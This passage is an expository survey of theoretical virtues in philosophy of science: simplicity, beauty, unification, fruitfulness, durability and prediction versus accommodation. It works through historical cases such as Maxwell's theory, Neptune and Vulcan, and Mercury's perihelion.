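The argument also requires that the particle, if it exists, will eventually show up, and that physicists can recognize it when it does. Real detections are often disputed, and a false alarm could add a reversal for the cautious physicist as well. Even when these conditions hold, the argument doesn't establish how probable the simpler hypothesis is at any given time. In a world with many undetected particles, the cautious physicist would be wrong about each one until somebody found it. Simplicity is truth-conducive here only in that preferring it is an efficient way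 to search. The argument also concerns the worst case, so someone with good reason to expect the particle could sensibly bet on it.

### Huemer's boundary asymmetry

Huemer also examines an argument that starts from the fact that complexity has a lower limit but no upper one. A theory cannot posit fewer than zero entities, but there is no limit to how many it can posit. Suppose we number the degrees of complexity 1, 2, 3 and so on, and ask how probable it is that the true theory has each degree. These probabilities must add up to 1, and there are infinitely many of them, so they must shrink towards zero, for example as ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

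However, the probabilities do not have to shrink at every step. They could be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.35, and halve from there on, which also adds up to 1. The truth would then most probably have the third degree of complexity. Huemer thinks such a peak would look arbitrary unless something were special about the third degree. But a scientist might have evidence that something is, and the argument does not rule that out. It shows only that extremely complex theories must, in the long run, be improbable, so it gives little help with a choice between two ordinary theories.

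Huemer also describes an argument that works even if the world is probably complex. Each new entity can have many different features, so there tend to be more complex theories than simple ones. Suppose there are two simple theories and ten complex ones, and a probability of 0.75 that one of the complex ones is true. If we divide the probability equally within each group, each complex theory gets 0.075 and each simple one 0.125. A scientist can therefore expect the true theory to be complex and still think each simple theory more probable than any one complex theory. But this result depends on how we group the theories and on dividing the probability equally within each group, so Kelly's objection applies to it too.

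These arguments work best when we can rank theories on one scale, such as the number of planets. Huemer doubts that they work for some philosophical questions. Physicalists, who hold that mental states depend entirely on physical ones, often claim that their view is simpler than dualism, which denies this. But the two sides mostly agree that mental and physical states exist and disagree about how they are related, so their views don't fall on a single endless scale. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, replies that philosophers also compare accounts of human practices, such as scientific explanation, and that scientific reasons for preferring one mechanism to several can apply there.

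Lange doesn't think simplicity always counts in a theory's favour. Sociologists and anthropologists may distrust a very simple hypothesis because they have found that most social events have many causes. Sober similarly holds that parsimony is reasonable only given background assumptions about the particular subject being studied.

How well simplicity guides the choice between theories depends on the subject, as the debate over the distribution of plants and animals illustrates. Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace held that species had spread across existing barriers, sometimes on floating ice or ocean currents. Their opponents proposed land bridges that had since vanished, and in the 1950s Léon Croizat argued for shifts in the Earth's crust. Darwin's theory required fewer things, and land bridges were easy to invent for each awkward case. But geologists later established that the continents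 had moved, so some of what the simpler theory left out was real.

### Beauty

Some scientists value simplicity as a kind of beauty. In 1980 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote of general relativity that "the real foundations come from the great beauty of the theory". He thought its beauty, more than the experimental evidence, was the real reason for believing it. Keas defines a beautiful theory as one that gives aesthetic pleasure to well-informed people whose faculties work properly. Symmetry can make a theory beautiful, and so can a conclusion that is surprising but seems inevitable once we understand it.

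Dirac's example of general relativity cannot show that beauty is evidence, because the theory had also passed its tests by then. A better test would be a beautiful theory with no other support. Kepler considered several such theories for the orbit of Mars, each an attractive closed curve, and Tycho's observations ruled them out.

James McAllister and Theo Kuipers both link scientists' taste in theories to past success. Kuipers suggests that scientists learn their subject through its most successful theories and come to like the features those theories share. Psychologists have found that people often grow to like things just from repeated exposure. If Kuipers is right, a sense of beauty could be a rough record of what has worked in a field. It could also mislead scientists on a new problem, as Galileo's attachment to circles may have misled him.

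The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections. First, Kuipers offers no direct evidence that scientists acquire their taste in this way. Second, to learn whether a feature is associated with success, we must also count the failed theories that had it. Early in the twentieth century, for example, physicists thought that matter consisted only of protons and electrons. That theory was wrong, though it was simpler than its replacement, which adds neutrons, neutrinos and two further forces. Students seldom learn much about theories like this, so their taste is based on a biased sample.

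Keas classes simplicity as a form of beauty partly because scientists describe it that way. They call equations elegant, and they admire how a few short formulas by Maxwell account for so much about electricity, magnetism and light. The formulas are simple because they are short, and they also show simplicity's counterpart, unification, because they cover such a range of facts. Keas admits that such reports are weak evidence on their own. Surveys and experiments could show whether people prefer simple explanations, but not whether that preference is justified.

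Sober takes nearly the opposite view. He calls himself a reductionist about parsimony, meaning that simplicity should affect what we believe only where probability theory or statistics gives a reason for it. He describes its appeal to our taste as a "subjective aesthetic frill". Keas replies that Forster and Sober do not claim that their statistical analysis covers every case of simplicity or unification, so some of the value of these virtues may be aesthetic and still bear on truth.

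That is possible, but a gap in the statistical account is not evidence for an aesthetic one. In the case of Hall's law, most physicists would probably find an exponent of exactly 2 more beautiful than 2.00000016. A statistician could explain part of that preference, because an exponent fixed at 2 leaves nothing to adjust. Anyone who claims there is a further reason to trust the rounder number needs to say what it is.

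Keas argues that simple theories are more likely to be approximately true in a world that is simple and unified enough for us to understand. But he also says that the opposite would hold in many more possible worlds. We would need evidence that we live in the first kind of world, and much of that evidence comes from theories that scientists chose partly for their simplicity.

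## Coverage virtues: scope, completeness and unification

Two equally simple theories can differ in how much they explain. McMullin, whom Keas quotes, gives a textbook example of a theory that brings separate subjects together. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism turned out to explain light as well.

In the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists had laws for the forces between electric charges, the forces between currents, and induction, in which a changing magnetic field drives a current through a wire. They explained light separately, as a wave in the ether. Maxwell added one new effect to the electrical laws, that a changing electric field produces a magnetic field. Physicists already knew that a changing magnetic field produces an electric one. Each field can therefore keep regenerating the other, and the disturbance travels as a wave with this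 speed:

speed = 1 / √(ε₀μ₀)

The constants ε₀ and μ₀ set the strength of electric and magnetic forces, and physicists can measure them with charges and wires in a laboratory. Together they determine the speed of electromagnetic waves, which is about 300,000 km/s by modern values. Maxwell got about 311,000 km/s from an 1856 experiment by Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch. This was close to the speed of light that Hippolyte Fizeau had measured, about 315,000 km/s, and Maxwell concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave.

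The table applies Zukerman's five coverage virtues to his theory. The rival is Weber's theory, which covered charges, currents and induction but not light.

| Virtue | Meaning | Maxwell's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | explaining more observations than a rival | explains optical measurements as well as electrical ones |
| Scope | applying beyond the facts it was built for | extends from electricity and magnetism to light |
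| Unification | explaining more kinds of fact with the same content | explains light with the equations for electricity and magnetism |
| Consilience | explaining facts from separate domains | covers both electricity and optics |
| Importance | explaining the facts that matter most | explains why light has the speed it has |

Every row depends on light, so giving the theory a point for each virtue would count one success five times. The distinctions are useful only because, in other cases, a theory can have some of these virtues without the others.

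### Counting observations and kinds of fact

LibreTexts' *Inference to the Best Explanation and the Seven Explanatory Virtues* gives an example in which someone finds a car window broken and an iPod missing. A thief would explain both facts, but so would a baseball that broke the window and a stray dog that took the iPod. The two explanations are equally complete, so the thief must be the better explanation for some other reason.

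The number of observations is also easy to inflate. Thagard (2017), in *A melhor explicação*, a Portuguese translation of the 1978 paper, borrows an example from C. S. Peirce. We may infer that a man is a Catholic priest because that would explain why he knows Latin, wears a black suit and white collar, and is celibate. The inference gains nothing by also explaining why his left trouser leg is black and why his right one is. Thagard therefore counts classes of facts, and relies on how scientists of the period sorted them. Newton and Huygens both treated reflection and refraction as separate classes. The distributions of finches and tortoises in the Galápagos probably form one class, unless Darwin had some reason to expect them to differ.

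Physicists in 1860 regarded electricity and light as separate subjects, but today they treat light as part of electromagnetism because of Maxwell's theory. The theory is therefore less consilient under today's classification than under the 1860 one, although it explains the same facts. To avoid this, it seems best to use the classes that scientists recognized before the theory appeared.

Zukerman also requires a consilient theory to specify what it cannot explain. This would guard against theories that can explain anything, but on a strict reading it disqualifies Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, because nothing in his equations indicated that they would fail for the photoelectric effect.

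Scope differs from depth, which concerns the same system under changed conditions. Filling the gap between two charged spheres with oil cuts the force between them by about half, and a theory that predicts this is deeper for it. Applying the same equations to starlight adds scope. Maxwell's theory also covered radio waves, which Heinrich Hertz first produced in the late 1880s. Until then, its predictions about them were untested, and people often count untested predictions against an explanation.

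Keas treats broad scope as another name for unification, but a theory can have broad scope without being unified. The seminar slides *The Best Explanation* give Thagard's example of Newton's particle theory of light, which explained many optical phenomena but needed a separate assumption for each. The wave theory used the same assumptions throughout.

The importance of the facts explained matters most when each of two theories explains something the other does not. Newton's gravity explained the tides and the paths of comets, but Descartes's theory of a whirling fluid explained why the planets all circle the Sun in the same direction, which gravity alone does not. Thagard offers two ways to compare such theories. One is to count the classes of facts each explains, which makes Newton's theory more consilient. The other requires the more consilient theory to explain everything its rival does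 and more, so neither qualifies. Where the two methods disagree, Thagard would favour the theory that explains the most important facts, or turn to other criteria.

A fact may be important because rival theories cannot easily explain it, as when Lavoisier showed that burning bodies gain weight although phlogiston was supposed to leave them. Such a fact is a reason to believe the theory that explains it. A fact may also be important only because particular people care about it. A telegraph company in 1865 would have cared more about signals in cables than about the colours of soap bubbles, but its interests had no bearing on which theory was true.

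### Zukerman's entailments

Zukerman holds that consilience implies unification and that unification implies completeness. Zukerman argues that consilience makes a demand about unexplained facts that unification does not, and that unification limits a theory's content while completeness does not. These reasons show that the first virtue in each pair demands something the second does not, but to imply the second, it must include all of the second's demands.

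Consilience does not limit a theory's content, so a theory can be consilient without unifying anything. An example is the old wave theory of light combined with Weber's theory of electricity and a list of the facts that neither explains.

Nor does unification guarantee completeness, because a theory can explain more kinds of fact and fewer observations. Suppose theories A and B have equal content and explain these numbers of observations:

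| Kind of fact | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Forces between charges | 10 | 0 |
| Forces between currents | 10 | 0 |
| Reflection of light | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total | 30 | 1,000 |

A is more unifying because it explains three kinds of fact and B explains only one, but B is more complete. The implication does hold when one theory explains everything its rival does and some further kind of fact. Maxwell's theory and Weber's came close to that, which may be why the claim looks plausible.

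For explanations of machine-learning models, Zukerman changes the definition so that a more unifying explanation is one that covers more observations with the same content. The implication then holds automatically, but kinds of fact no longer matter. In the example of the car with four doors and a large boot, the unifying explanation adds that the model accepts 70 of the 80 cars with those features, which shows how far the explanation applies. But all 80 are cars of one type, so by the original definition the explanation has become more complete without becoming more unifying.

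### Kitcher's argument patterns

The philosopher Philip Kitcher holds that to explain is to unify. *Explanatory Unification* (Kitcher, 1981) developed this view as an alternative to the covering-law model, which treats an explanation as a derivation from laws of nature. That model counts some derivations as explanations when they are not. We can derive the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, the height of the Sun in the sky and the laws of light, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, if a magician casts a spell on some table salt, we can derive that it will dissolve from the true generalization that all salt under a spell dissolves in water, but the spell is irrelevant.

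Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, therefore judges derivations together. A derivation explains its conclusion if it belongs to the set that best organizes everything scientists accept, and the best set derives many conclusions from few argument patterns. An argument pattern is an argument with blanks in it, plus instructions for filling the blanks and a note of which lines follow from which. A pattern for Maxwell's theory might look like this:

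1. Maxwell's equations hold.
2. System S contains charges, currents and materials in arrangement C.
3. So the electric and magnetic fields in S behave in way F.
4. So an observer of S will find O.

Physicists can use one pattern of derivation, based on Maxwell's equations, to work out both the current in a coil when a magnet moves through it and the share of light a window reflects, which is about 4 per cent at each surface of the glass for light that hits it head-on. Before Maxwell, they needed a different pattern for each.

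An obvious objection is that anyone can reduce the number of patterns by joining unrelated claims. We could combine "like charges repel" and "all bread nourishes" into one statement and infer each half from it. The pattern "A and B, therefore A" yields any conclusion we like but unifies nothing. Kitcher can exclude it because he also requires patterns to be stringent, meaning that they restrict what may fill the blanks, and this pattern allows any statement as A or B.

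It is hard to decide how stringent a pattern should be. Blanco, Ginnobili and Lorenzano (2019), in *La capacidad unificadora de las teorías científicas*, object that the demand for stringency conflicts with the variety of applications typical of unifying theories. The second line of Maxwell's pattern has to fit a coil, a window and the light from a star, so its instructions must be fairly loose. Kitcher gives no general rule for trading stringency against the numbers of patterns and conclusions. He accepts that there may sometimes be no definite answer, but thinks the comparisons needed in real scientific cases are usually clear.

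Kitcher responds to the flagpole case by saying that it is better to derive the sizes of things from how they came about than from their shadows, since that also works for objects that cast no shadow. On his view, we regard the pole as the cause and the shadow as the effect because the best set of derivations runs in that order. *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* argues that unifying power alone cannot give explanations the right direction. Astronomy seems to support this objection. With Newton's laws, we can work out where the planets were last year from where they are now as easily as where they will be next year. Both patterns of derivation yield a great many conclusions, but the planets' present positions do not explain their past ones.

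### Myrvold's measure

Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, avoids counting patterns or kinds of fact. He proposes that a hypothesis unifies two facts when it makes one informative about the other. The information that a fact p gives about a fact q, in bits, is:

I(p, q) = log₂ (probability of q given p / probability of q)

This is 0 if p is irrelevant to q, and 1 if learning p doubles the probability of q. The degree to which a hypothesis h unifies them is the information p gives about q if we assume h, minus the information it gives if we do not:

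U = I(p, q assuming h) − I(p, q)

In Maxwell's case, let p be the claim that the speed calculated from the electrical constants is in a certain range, and q the claim that the speed of light is in the same range. As an example with invented figures, suppose a physicist who knows neither fact divides the possible speeds into 16 equally probable ranges. The physicist gives a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that light is an electromagnetic wave and 0.9 to the hypothesis that light and electricity are unrelated.

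| | Light is an electromagnetic wave | Light and electricity are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability of p | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Probability of q | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Probability of p and q | 1/16 | 1/256 |
| Posterior after learning both | 0.64 | 0.36 |

If light is an electromagnetic wave, p guarantees q and raises its probability from 1/16 to 1, a gain of 4 bits. If we do not assume this, p still raises the probability of q from 0.0625 to about 0.156, because the hypothesis might be true. That gain is about 1.3 bits, so U, the difference between the two, is about 2.7.

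Myrvold proves that the support two facts jointly give a hypothesis equals the support from each alone plus U. Here neither fact alone gives any support, because each is equally probable on both hypotheses. The whole increase from 0.1 to 0.64 therefore comes from unification. The physicist doesn't need to assume beforehand that nature is unified. (*From Probability to Consilience* (2020) includes a similar quantity, "co-explanation", in a longer formula for comparing explanations.)

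The measure avoids the objection about joining unrelated claims. Given the hypothesis "p and q", both facts are certain and neither can make the other more probable, so U is 0 for any two facts that were independent beforehand.

For the same reason, a version of Maxwell's theory with all its numbers filled in fails to unify p and q. Myrvold therefore applies the measure to theories whose numbers have not been filled in. Filling in the numbers reduces the prior probability of the more unified theory by a smaller factor. Each complete version of the electromagnetic hypothesis has a prior of 0.1/16, or about 0.006, and each complete version of its rival has a prior of 0.9/256, or about 0.0035.

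A rival theory can also connect the same facts if we add a rule to it. In Copernicus's system, Mars's orbital period of 1.88 years fixes the time between its episodes of backward motion at 1 / (1 − 1/1.88), or 2.14 years. In Ptolemy's system the two numbers are independent unless we add a rule, as Ptolemy did, that ties the epicycles to the Sun's motion. With that rule, his system unifies the two numbers as well as Copernicus's does. Myrvold replies that the version with the rule must have a much lower prior probability than Ptolemy's system in general, because it is only one of the many forms the system could take. The low prior is a good reason not to believe that version, but the measure still does not capture everything we want from an explanation. For example, the claim that light and electricity are unrelated and their two speeds happen to match makes one speed as informative about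 the other as Maxwell's theory does, but it does not explain why they match.

Connecting facts also makes a theory easier to refute. If the force of gravity weakens with distance to the power n, a nearly circular orbit turns by this angle in each revolution:

360° × (1 / √(3 − n) − 1)

For n = 2 the angle is zero. Hall's exponent of 2.00000016 gives about 0.1 arcseconds per orbit (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds, the discrepancy Hall wanted to explain. But if one law governs all bodies, the same exponent must also fit the Moon, and it did not.

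*On a Bayesian Analysis of the Virtue of Unification* compares Myrvold's measure with Timothy McGrew's proof that, other things being equal, a hypothesis that unifies its evidence is more probable than one that does not. Forster, in *Discussion*, agrees that Myrvold has captured an important feature of unified theories, but thinks its value lies in predictive accuracy. On the account Forster developed with Sober, unified theories are better because they overfit less, and this advantage shrinks as measurements become more precise. On Myrvold's account, the advantage grows in the example above, where using 1,024 ranges of speed instead of 16 would raise the posterior for the electromagnetic hypothesis to 0.99.

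In *On the Evidential Import of Unification* (2015), Myrvold distinguishes informational unification from tracing several phenomena to a common origin. Maxwell's theory does both, since it attributes light, radio waves and induction to the same fields. Myrvold argues that only the informational kind adds to a theory's support. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid reply in *Unification and Surprise* that his view of evidence is too narrow and should include observations outside the theory's intended domain.

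### Where unification belongs

Keas classes unification as an aesthetic virtue if it comes early and as a form of fruitfulness if it comes late. McMullin counts only late unification. He calls it consilience, after William Whewell, who thought a theory especially credible if it explained facts it was not built for. Timing makes no difference in Zukerman's scheme.

How we classify Maxwell's explanation of light depends on when we date his theory. He published his treatment of magnetism and currents in 1861, extended it to light in 1862, and restated the whole theory in 1865. If we date the theory from 1861, light was a surprising extension, which Keas would count as fruitfulness. If we date it from 1865, the theory explained light from the beginning, and Keas would count the same success as unification, which he classes as an aesthetic virtue. McMullin calls Maxwell's theory the textbook example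 of consilience, but only on the assumption that its unifying power "manifests itself over time".

The classification affects how strongly unification counts as a reason to believe a theory. Keas gives late unification more weight, although he thinks early unification may also have some bearing on truth. Giving unification its own class does not necessarily make it a stronger reason for belief. Zukerman applies Bas van Fraassen's division between epistemic and pragmatic virtues to the classes, and counts coverage and aesthetic virtues as pragmatic and diachronic virtues as epistemic. On this scheme, Maxwell's explanation of light is a reason to believe his theory if we treat it as a later discovery, but only a convenience if we treat it as part of the original theory.

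The kind of unification that Myrvold measures seems to belong with the evidential virtues, not with the aesthetic ones, where Keas puts it. The agreement between the calculated speed of electromagnetic waves and the measured speed of light supports Maxwell's theory by the same amount in 1862 and 1865, whether or not anyone finds it beautiful. There is no comparable proof that using fewer argument patterns or finding a common origin adds support, so Keas may be right to give those less weight.

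Moving unification to the evidential class also risks counting it twice. Myrvold imagines a preacher who urges a man to raise his confidence in unifying hypotheses. When the man asks whether he should raise it more than he would anyway, the preacher answers, "Exactly as much as you would anyway." Scientists who compare theories by how probable each makes the evidence as a whole have already counted this kind of unification. They would need to add it separately only if they had judged the theories one fact at a time.

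## Virtues that show only over time

Keas's diachronic virtues are durability, fruitfulness and applicability, which a theory can show only over time. When Maxwell published his full theory of electromagnetism in 1865, physicists could compare it with existing measurements, check it for contradictions and count its assumptions, but they could not yet say whether it would pass new tests, lead to discoveries or have any practical use. Hertz later confirmed the theory by producing radio waves, and by the late 1890s Guglielmo Marconi was using them to send messages.

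A theory can acquire these virtues only over time. How well it fits existing data is already settled when it appears, even though scientists may need years to work it out. But a test has no result until someone carries it out, so a new theory can be promising without yet having a track record.

### Durability

A theory is durable if it has survived testing, either because its predictions came true or because it plausibly accommodated unexpected new data. Age alone does not make a theory durable. Ptolemy's system lasted about fourteen centuries, although tables based on it could misplace Mars by several degrees. A theory becomes less durable when a prediction fails, or when its defenders explain the failure away with an ad hoc addition.

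Keas lets accommodation count because theories about the distant past often make few exact predictions. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. Their evidence was a thin layer of clay rich in iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. The theory did not predict where the asteroid had landed. About ten years later, geologists identified a buried crater in Mexico whose age and size fit the theory.

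Keas separates durability from fruitfulness partly by when a prediction was made. A successful prediction adds to a theory's durability if the theorist made it while constructing the theory, and to its fruitfulness if somebody derived it afterwards. This rule gives odd results. In November 1915, while still completing general relativity, Einstein calculated how far the Sun bends starlight, and in 1916 he derived gravitational waves. By Keas's rule, the eclipse of 1919 made the theory more durable and the detection of gravitational waves in 2015 made it more fruitful, even though both observations tested consequences of the same equations. It seems better to ask whether a success merely confirmed the theory or also opened up something new, as detecting gravitational waves did for astronomy.

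### Fruitfulness

A fruitful theory leads to further discoveries. It may do so by making predictions its author did not have in mind, by gaining additions that are not ad hoc, or by explaining a new domain of facts in a surprising way, which Whewell called consilience.

McMullin's *Values in Science* (1983) describes another form of fruitfulness. He thinks a good theory has imaginative resources, rather like those of a metaphor, which suggest to scientists how to extend it and how to deal with results that do not fit. His example is electron spin, which Ivani's *What we (should) talk about when we talk about fruitfulness* (2018) also discusses. Bohr's model of the atom could not explain how hydrogen behaves in a magnetic field, and physicists solved the problem by supposing that the electron spins. McMullin holds that the model itself suggested this addition, and that a long record of such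 additions is a sign that a theory is at least roughly true.

Samuel Schindler denies that spin is a genuine example of fruitfulness. There is some reason to agree, since Lorentz calculated that the surface of a spinning electron would have to move faster than light. Schindler also notes in *Theoretical Fertility McMullin-style* (2017) that philosophers today usually use "fruitfulness" more narrowly, to mean success with novel predictions.

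Newton-Smith's smoothness, the ease with which defenders can adjust a theory after a failure, is close to what McMullin describes. The ideal gas law is a good illustration. It follows from treating molecules as points that do not attract each other, and it fails for dense gases. The theory shows where to look for the fault, because real molecules take up space and do attract each other. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals corrected the law for both effects:

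(P + a / V²)(V − b) = RT

Here P is the pressure, V the volume of one mole of gas (a standard quantity), T the temperature and R a constant. The number a allows for the attraction between molecules and b for the space they occupy. For a mole of carbon dioxide in half a litre at 27 °C, the ideal law gives about 49 atmospheres. The corrected law gives about 39, which is close to the measured pressure.

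Nolan (1999), in *Is Fertility Virtuous In Its Own Right?*, argues that fruitfulness adds nothing to the other virtues. Saying that a theory raises many new problems and needs many changes sounds like a criticism. Kuhn suggested that scientists like such theories because they want something to work on, but that makes fruitfulness a merely practical attraction. Nolan thinks people value the prospect of improvement, such as greater accuracy or unity, as they value a lottery ticket for the prize it might win. Hugh Lacey, whom Ivani cites, similarly treats fruitfulness as a reason to try a theory out rather than to accept it.

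The prospect of future improvement cannot explain why a theory's past improvement counts in its favour, so a different explanation is needed. Nolan's example is the atomic theory of gases. John Dalton's version was false in its details, but the general claim that gases are made of atoms or molecules, which explain their behaviour, survived. Scientists made this claim before much of the evidence for it came in, so the later successes count as new confirmation of the claim, and this confirmation also supports today's version of the theory. If somebody invented a rival now to fit the same evidence, the general idea behind it would have no such history.

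This explanation works only if evidence found after a theory is proposed supports it more than evidence that was already known. Nolan accepts that if later evidence does not provide more support, a record of fruitfulness is no reason to believe a theory. He also mentions that the phlogiston theory and the mechanics of the ether were fairly fruitful in their day.

### Uranus and Mercury

Soon after William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers noticed that it strayed from the path Newton's laws predicted. Most expected to solve the problem without changing the laws, because the laws had passed so many tests. At first it was reasonable to blame the observations. By the 1830s many suspected that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, but nobody knew where to look until Leverrier and Adams calculated its position.

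Leverrier's predicted position, the better of the two, was within one degree of where Galle found Neptune. A random guess along the zodiac would come that close about once in 180 tries. Leverrier was partly lucky, though, because he thought the planet was about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and it is actually about 30 times as far. In 1859 he applied the same reasoning to Mercury.

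| | Neptune | Vulcan |
|---|---|---|
| Planet that strayed | Uranus | Mercury |
| Size of the discrepancy | about 2 minutes of arc by 1845 | 38 seconds of arc per century, by Leverrier's figures |
| Laws assumed | Newton's | Newton's |
| How to check | point a telescope at the calculated place | look for a dot crossing the Sun, or search near the Sun during an eclipse |
| Earlier success of the method | none | Neptune |
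| Result | found in 1846 | no confirmed sighting |

In most respects Vulcan looked more promising in 1859 than Neptune had in 1846, because inferring an unseen planet from irregularities in another planet's orbit had already worked once. But Leverrier realized that a single planet large enough to disturb Mercury should have been bright enough for someone to notice, so he first proposed a group of small bodies, which was harder to refute. The lack of sightings was not decisive evidence against a single planet, since Neptune had also gone unrecognized.

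The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes three ways, distinguished by the philosopher Elie Zahar, that a change to a theory can be ad hoc. The change may make no new predictions, make some that nobody has confirmed, or go against the spirit of the research programme. Leverrier's proposals of Neptune and Vulcan both implied something new that astronomers could look for, and both were in the spirit of Newtonian astronomy. Neither was confirmed when he made it. Astronomers confirmed Neptune in September 1846 but never confirmed Vulcan. They could therefore tell in advance that each addition was testable and fitted the theory, but not which would be fruitful.

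Keas puts the failure in context by drawing on George Smith's history of gravity research. Smith found that astronomers were mainly asking whether they could find a detectable physical source, compatible with Newton's theory, for each discrepancy. They nearly always found one, and adding it to their calculations often revealed a smaller discrepancy. For example, they could not have seen Neptune's effect on Uranus without first allowing for Saturn's larger one.

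The long axis of Mercury's orbit turns by about 575 arcseconds per century. In Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these. Astronomers noticed the remaining 43 only because the theory explained the rest so well. General relativity accounts for the 43 and leaves the 532 almost unchanged, so most of what astronomers had learned from Newton's theory survived its replacement.

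Ivani looks for a way to judge a theory's fruitfulness before it has a track record, by examining the questions researchers ask and the strategies they use to form hypotheses. Ivani's example is a school of evolutionary psychology that explains mental traits as adaptations, traits that natural selection favoured because they solved problems for our ancestors. Its members ask what function a trait such as jealousy has, and they have produced many hypotheses. Elisabeth Lloyd objects that this question allows only functions as answers. If they asked which evolutionary factors shaped the trait, they could also consider that it might be a by-product of another trait. Ivani agrees and concludes that the number of hypotheses does not measure fruitfulness. The question about function works well in evolutionary medicine, where researchers also ask other questions.

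By this standard, the question "Which unseen body is pulling on Mercury?" was too narrow, because it excluded the possibility that the law of gravity was slightly wrong. But the same question about Uranus had led to the discovery of Neptune. Lloyd could name the answers that the psychologists were leaving out because biologists already knew that traits can be by-products, whereas in 1859 nobody had a worked-out alternative to Newton's law. Ivani's method can identify a question that ignores known possibilities, but it is much less useful when nobody has thought of the right answer.

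### Prediction and accommodation

Mercury's orbit is also a standard case in the dispute over whether a theory gains more support by predicting a fact than by accommodating it. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for over half a century when Einstein explained it in 1915, so he did not predict it if only unknown facts can be predicted. Many philosophers now define prediction differently. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén 2025) defines a hypothesis as accommodating data if someone designed it to fit them, and as predicting data if it fits them without such design. Einstein's theory is usually said to have predicted Mercury's orbit in this sense.

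In the nineteenth century, Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later argued that prediction seems special because people who propose a hypothesis before they have the data usually have some other reason for it. In his view, that reason, rather than the timing, makes the hypothesis more credible.

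Some philosophers have gone further than Whewell and claimed that a theory gets no support from data it was built to fit. Colin Howson refuted this with an example. Suppose we draw 1,000 tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 600 are black. We then propose that about 60 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black. We built this hypothesis from the data, and the data support it very well.

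Most defenders of prediction now claim only that successful prediction is a sign of some other merit. Patrick Maher imagines a person who watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down 100 results in advance, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. We would trust only the second person about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so even if we had thought there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that this person had a reliable method, we should now be almost certain of it.

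*Prediction and accommodation revisited* replies that Maher's account gives no scientifically significant role to the order in which theory and evidence appear. This seems right for the coin example. The correct predictions matter there because they are our only evidence about a method we cannot see, whereas scientists can usually examine a theory directly.

In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober argue that successful prediction is evidence against overfitting. If a scientist fits a curve to twenty noisy measurements, the curve may follow their errors. If the scientist instead fits the curve to ten of the measurements and it passes close to the other ten, it has probably not followed the errors. But Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already known, is a defective method only when scientists do not guard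 against overfitting. Someone who uses Akaike's criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, can fit the curve to all twenty points.

Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, accepts that accommodation has such problems but argues that prediction has its own, so its advantage is at best small and can often be outweighed by more accommodated data. Syrjänen also notes that many scientists compete to make successful predictions. If a thousand theorists each make an independent prediction with a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming true by luck, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent.

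Syrjänen prefers an approach that John Worrall developed, in which only the logical relation between theory and evidence counts. A theory predicts a result if the result follows from its principles together with suitable auxiliary assumptions. It accommodates the result if somebody has to put it in by hand. General relativity gives this angle, in radians, for the turning of an orbit in each revolution:

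6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here M is the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance from the Sun and e a measure of how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury the formula gives about 0.1035 arcseconds per revolution, or 43 per century. Astronomers and physicists had measured every quantity in it for other purposes. Hall also got 43, but only because he chose his exponent to produce it.

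The logical approach also avoids questions about what a theorist was thinking. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso found that an earlier version of his theory gave only 18 seconds of arc per century for Mercury, and Einstein later listed this among his reasons for abandoning that version. Mercury therefore had some influence on general relativity, and one could argue that Einstein partly designed the theory to fit its orbit. On Worrall's view, whether he did does not matter, because the formula contains no number that anyone could have adjusted.

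We cannot always tell how much a theorist adjusted a theory to fit known data. A large computer model may have hundreds of settings, and its builders may not remember why they chose each one. A successful prediction is then useful evidence that they did not simply tune the model to the old data. This supports Hitchcock and Sober's point, but not the idea that prediction is better in itself.

Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage too. A scientist who already has a hypothesis might fabricate or adjust data to support it, but nobody can do that for a hypothesis that does not exist yet. Accommodated data are therefore more likely to be accurate, other things being equal. Prediction could still have a different advantage. The advantage of accommodation matters most where people suspect fraud. Dellsén mentions climate science, where sceptics cannot reasonably claim that scientists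 faked old temperature records to suit a model built later.

### Applicability

A theory has applicability if people who use it to act or to control things do better than they would without it. Engineers use relativity, for example, to correct the clocks on navigation satellites, which would otherwise run about 38 microseconds a day faster than clocks on the ground. Receivers work out distances from how long radio signals take to arrive, and a signal travels about 11 km in 38 microseconds.

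Keas added this virtue because he thinks practical success is evidence as well as a benefit. He relies on Evandro Agazzi, who points out that the plan for a machine contains predictions from the theories behind it. If the machine works, those predictions have come true. Similarly, Ian Hacking argues that we become completely convinced that electrons are real when we regularly build devices that use them to investigate something else. Agazzi calls technology the last decisive step in confirming a theory, which Keas considers an exaggeration.

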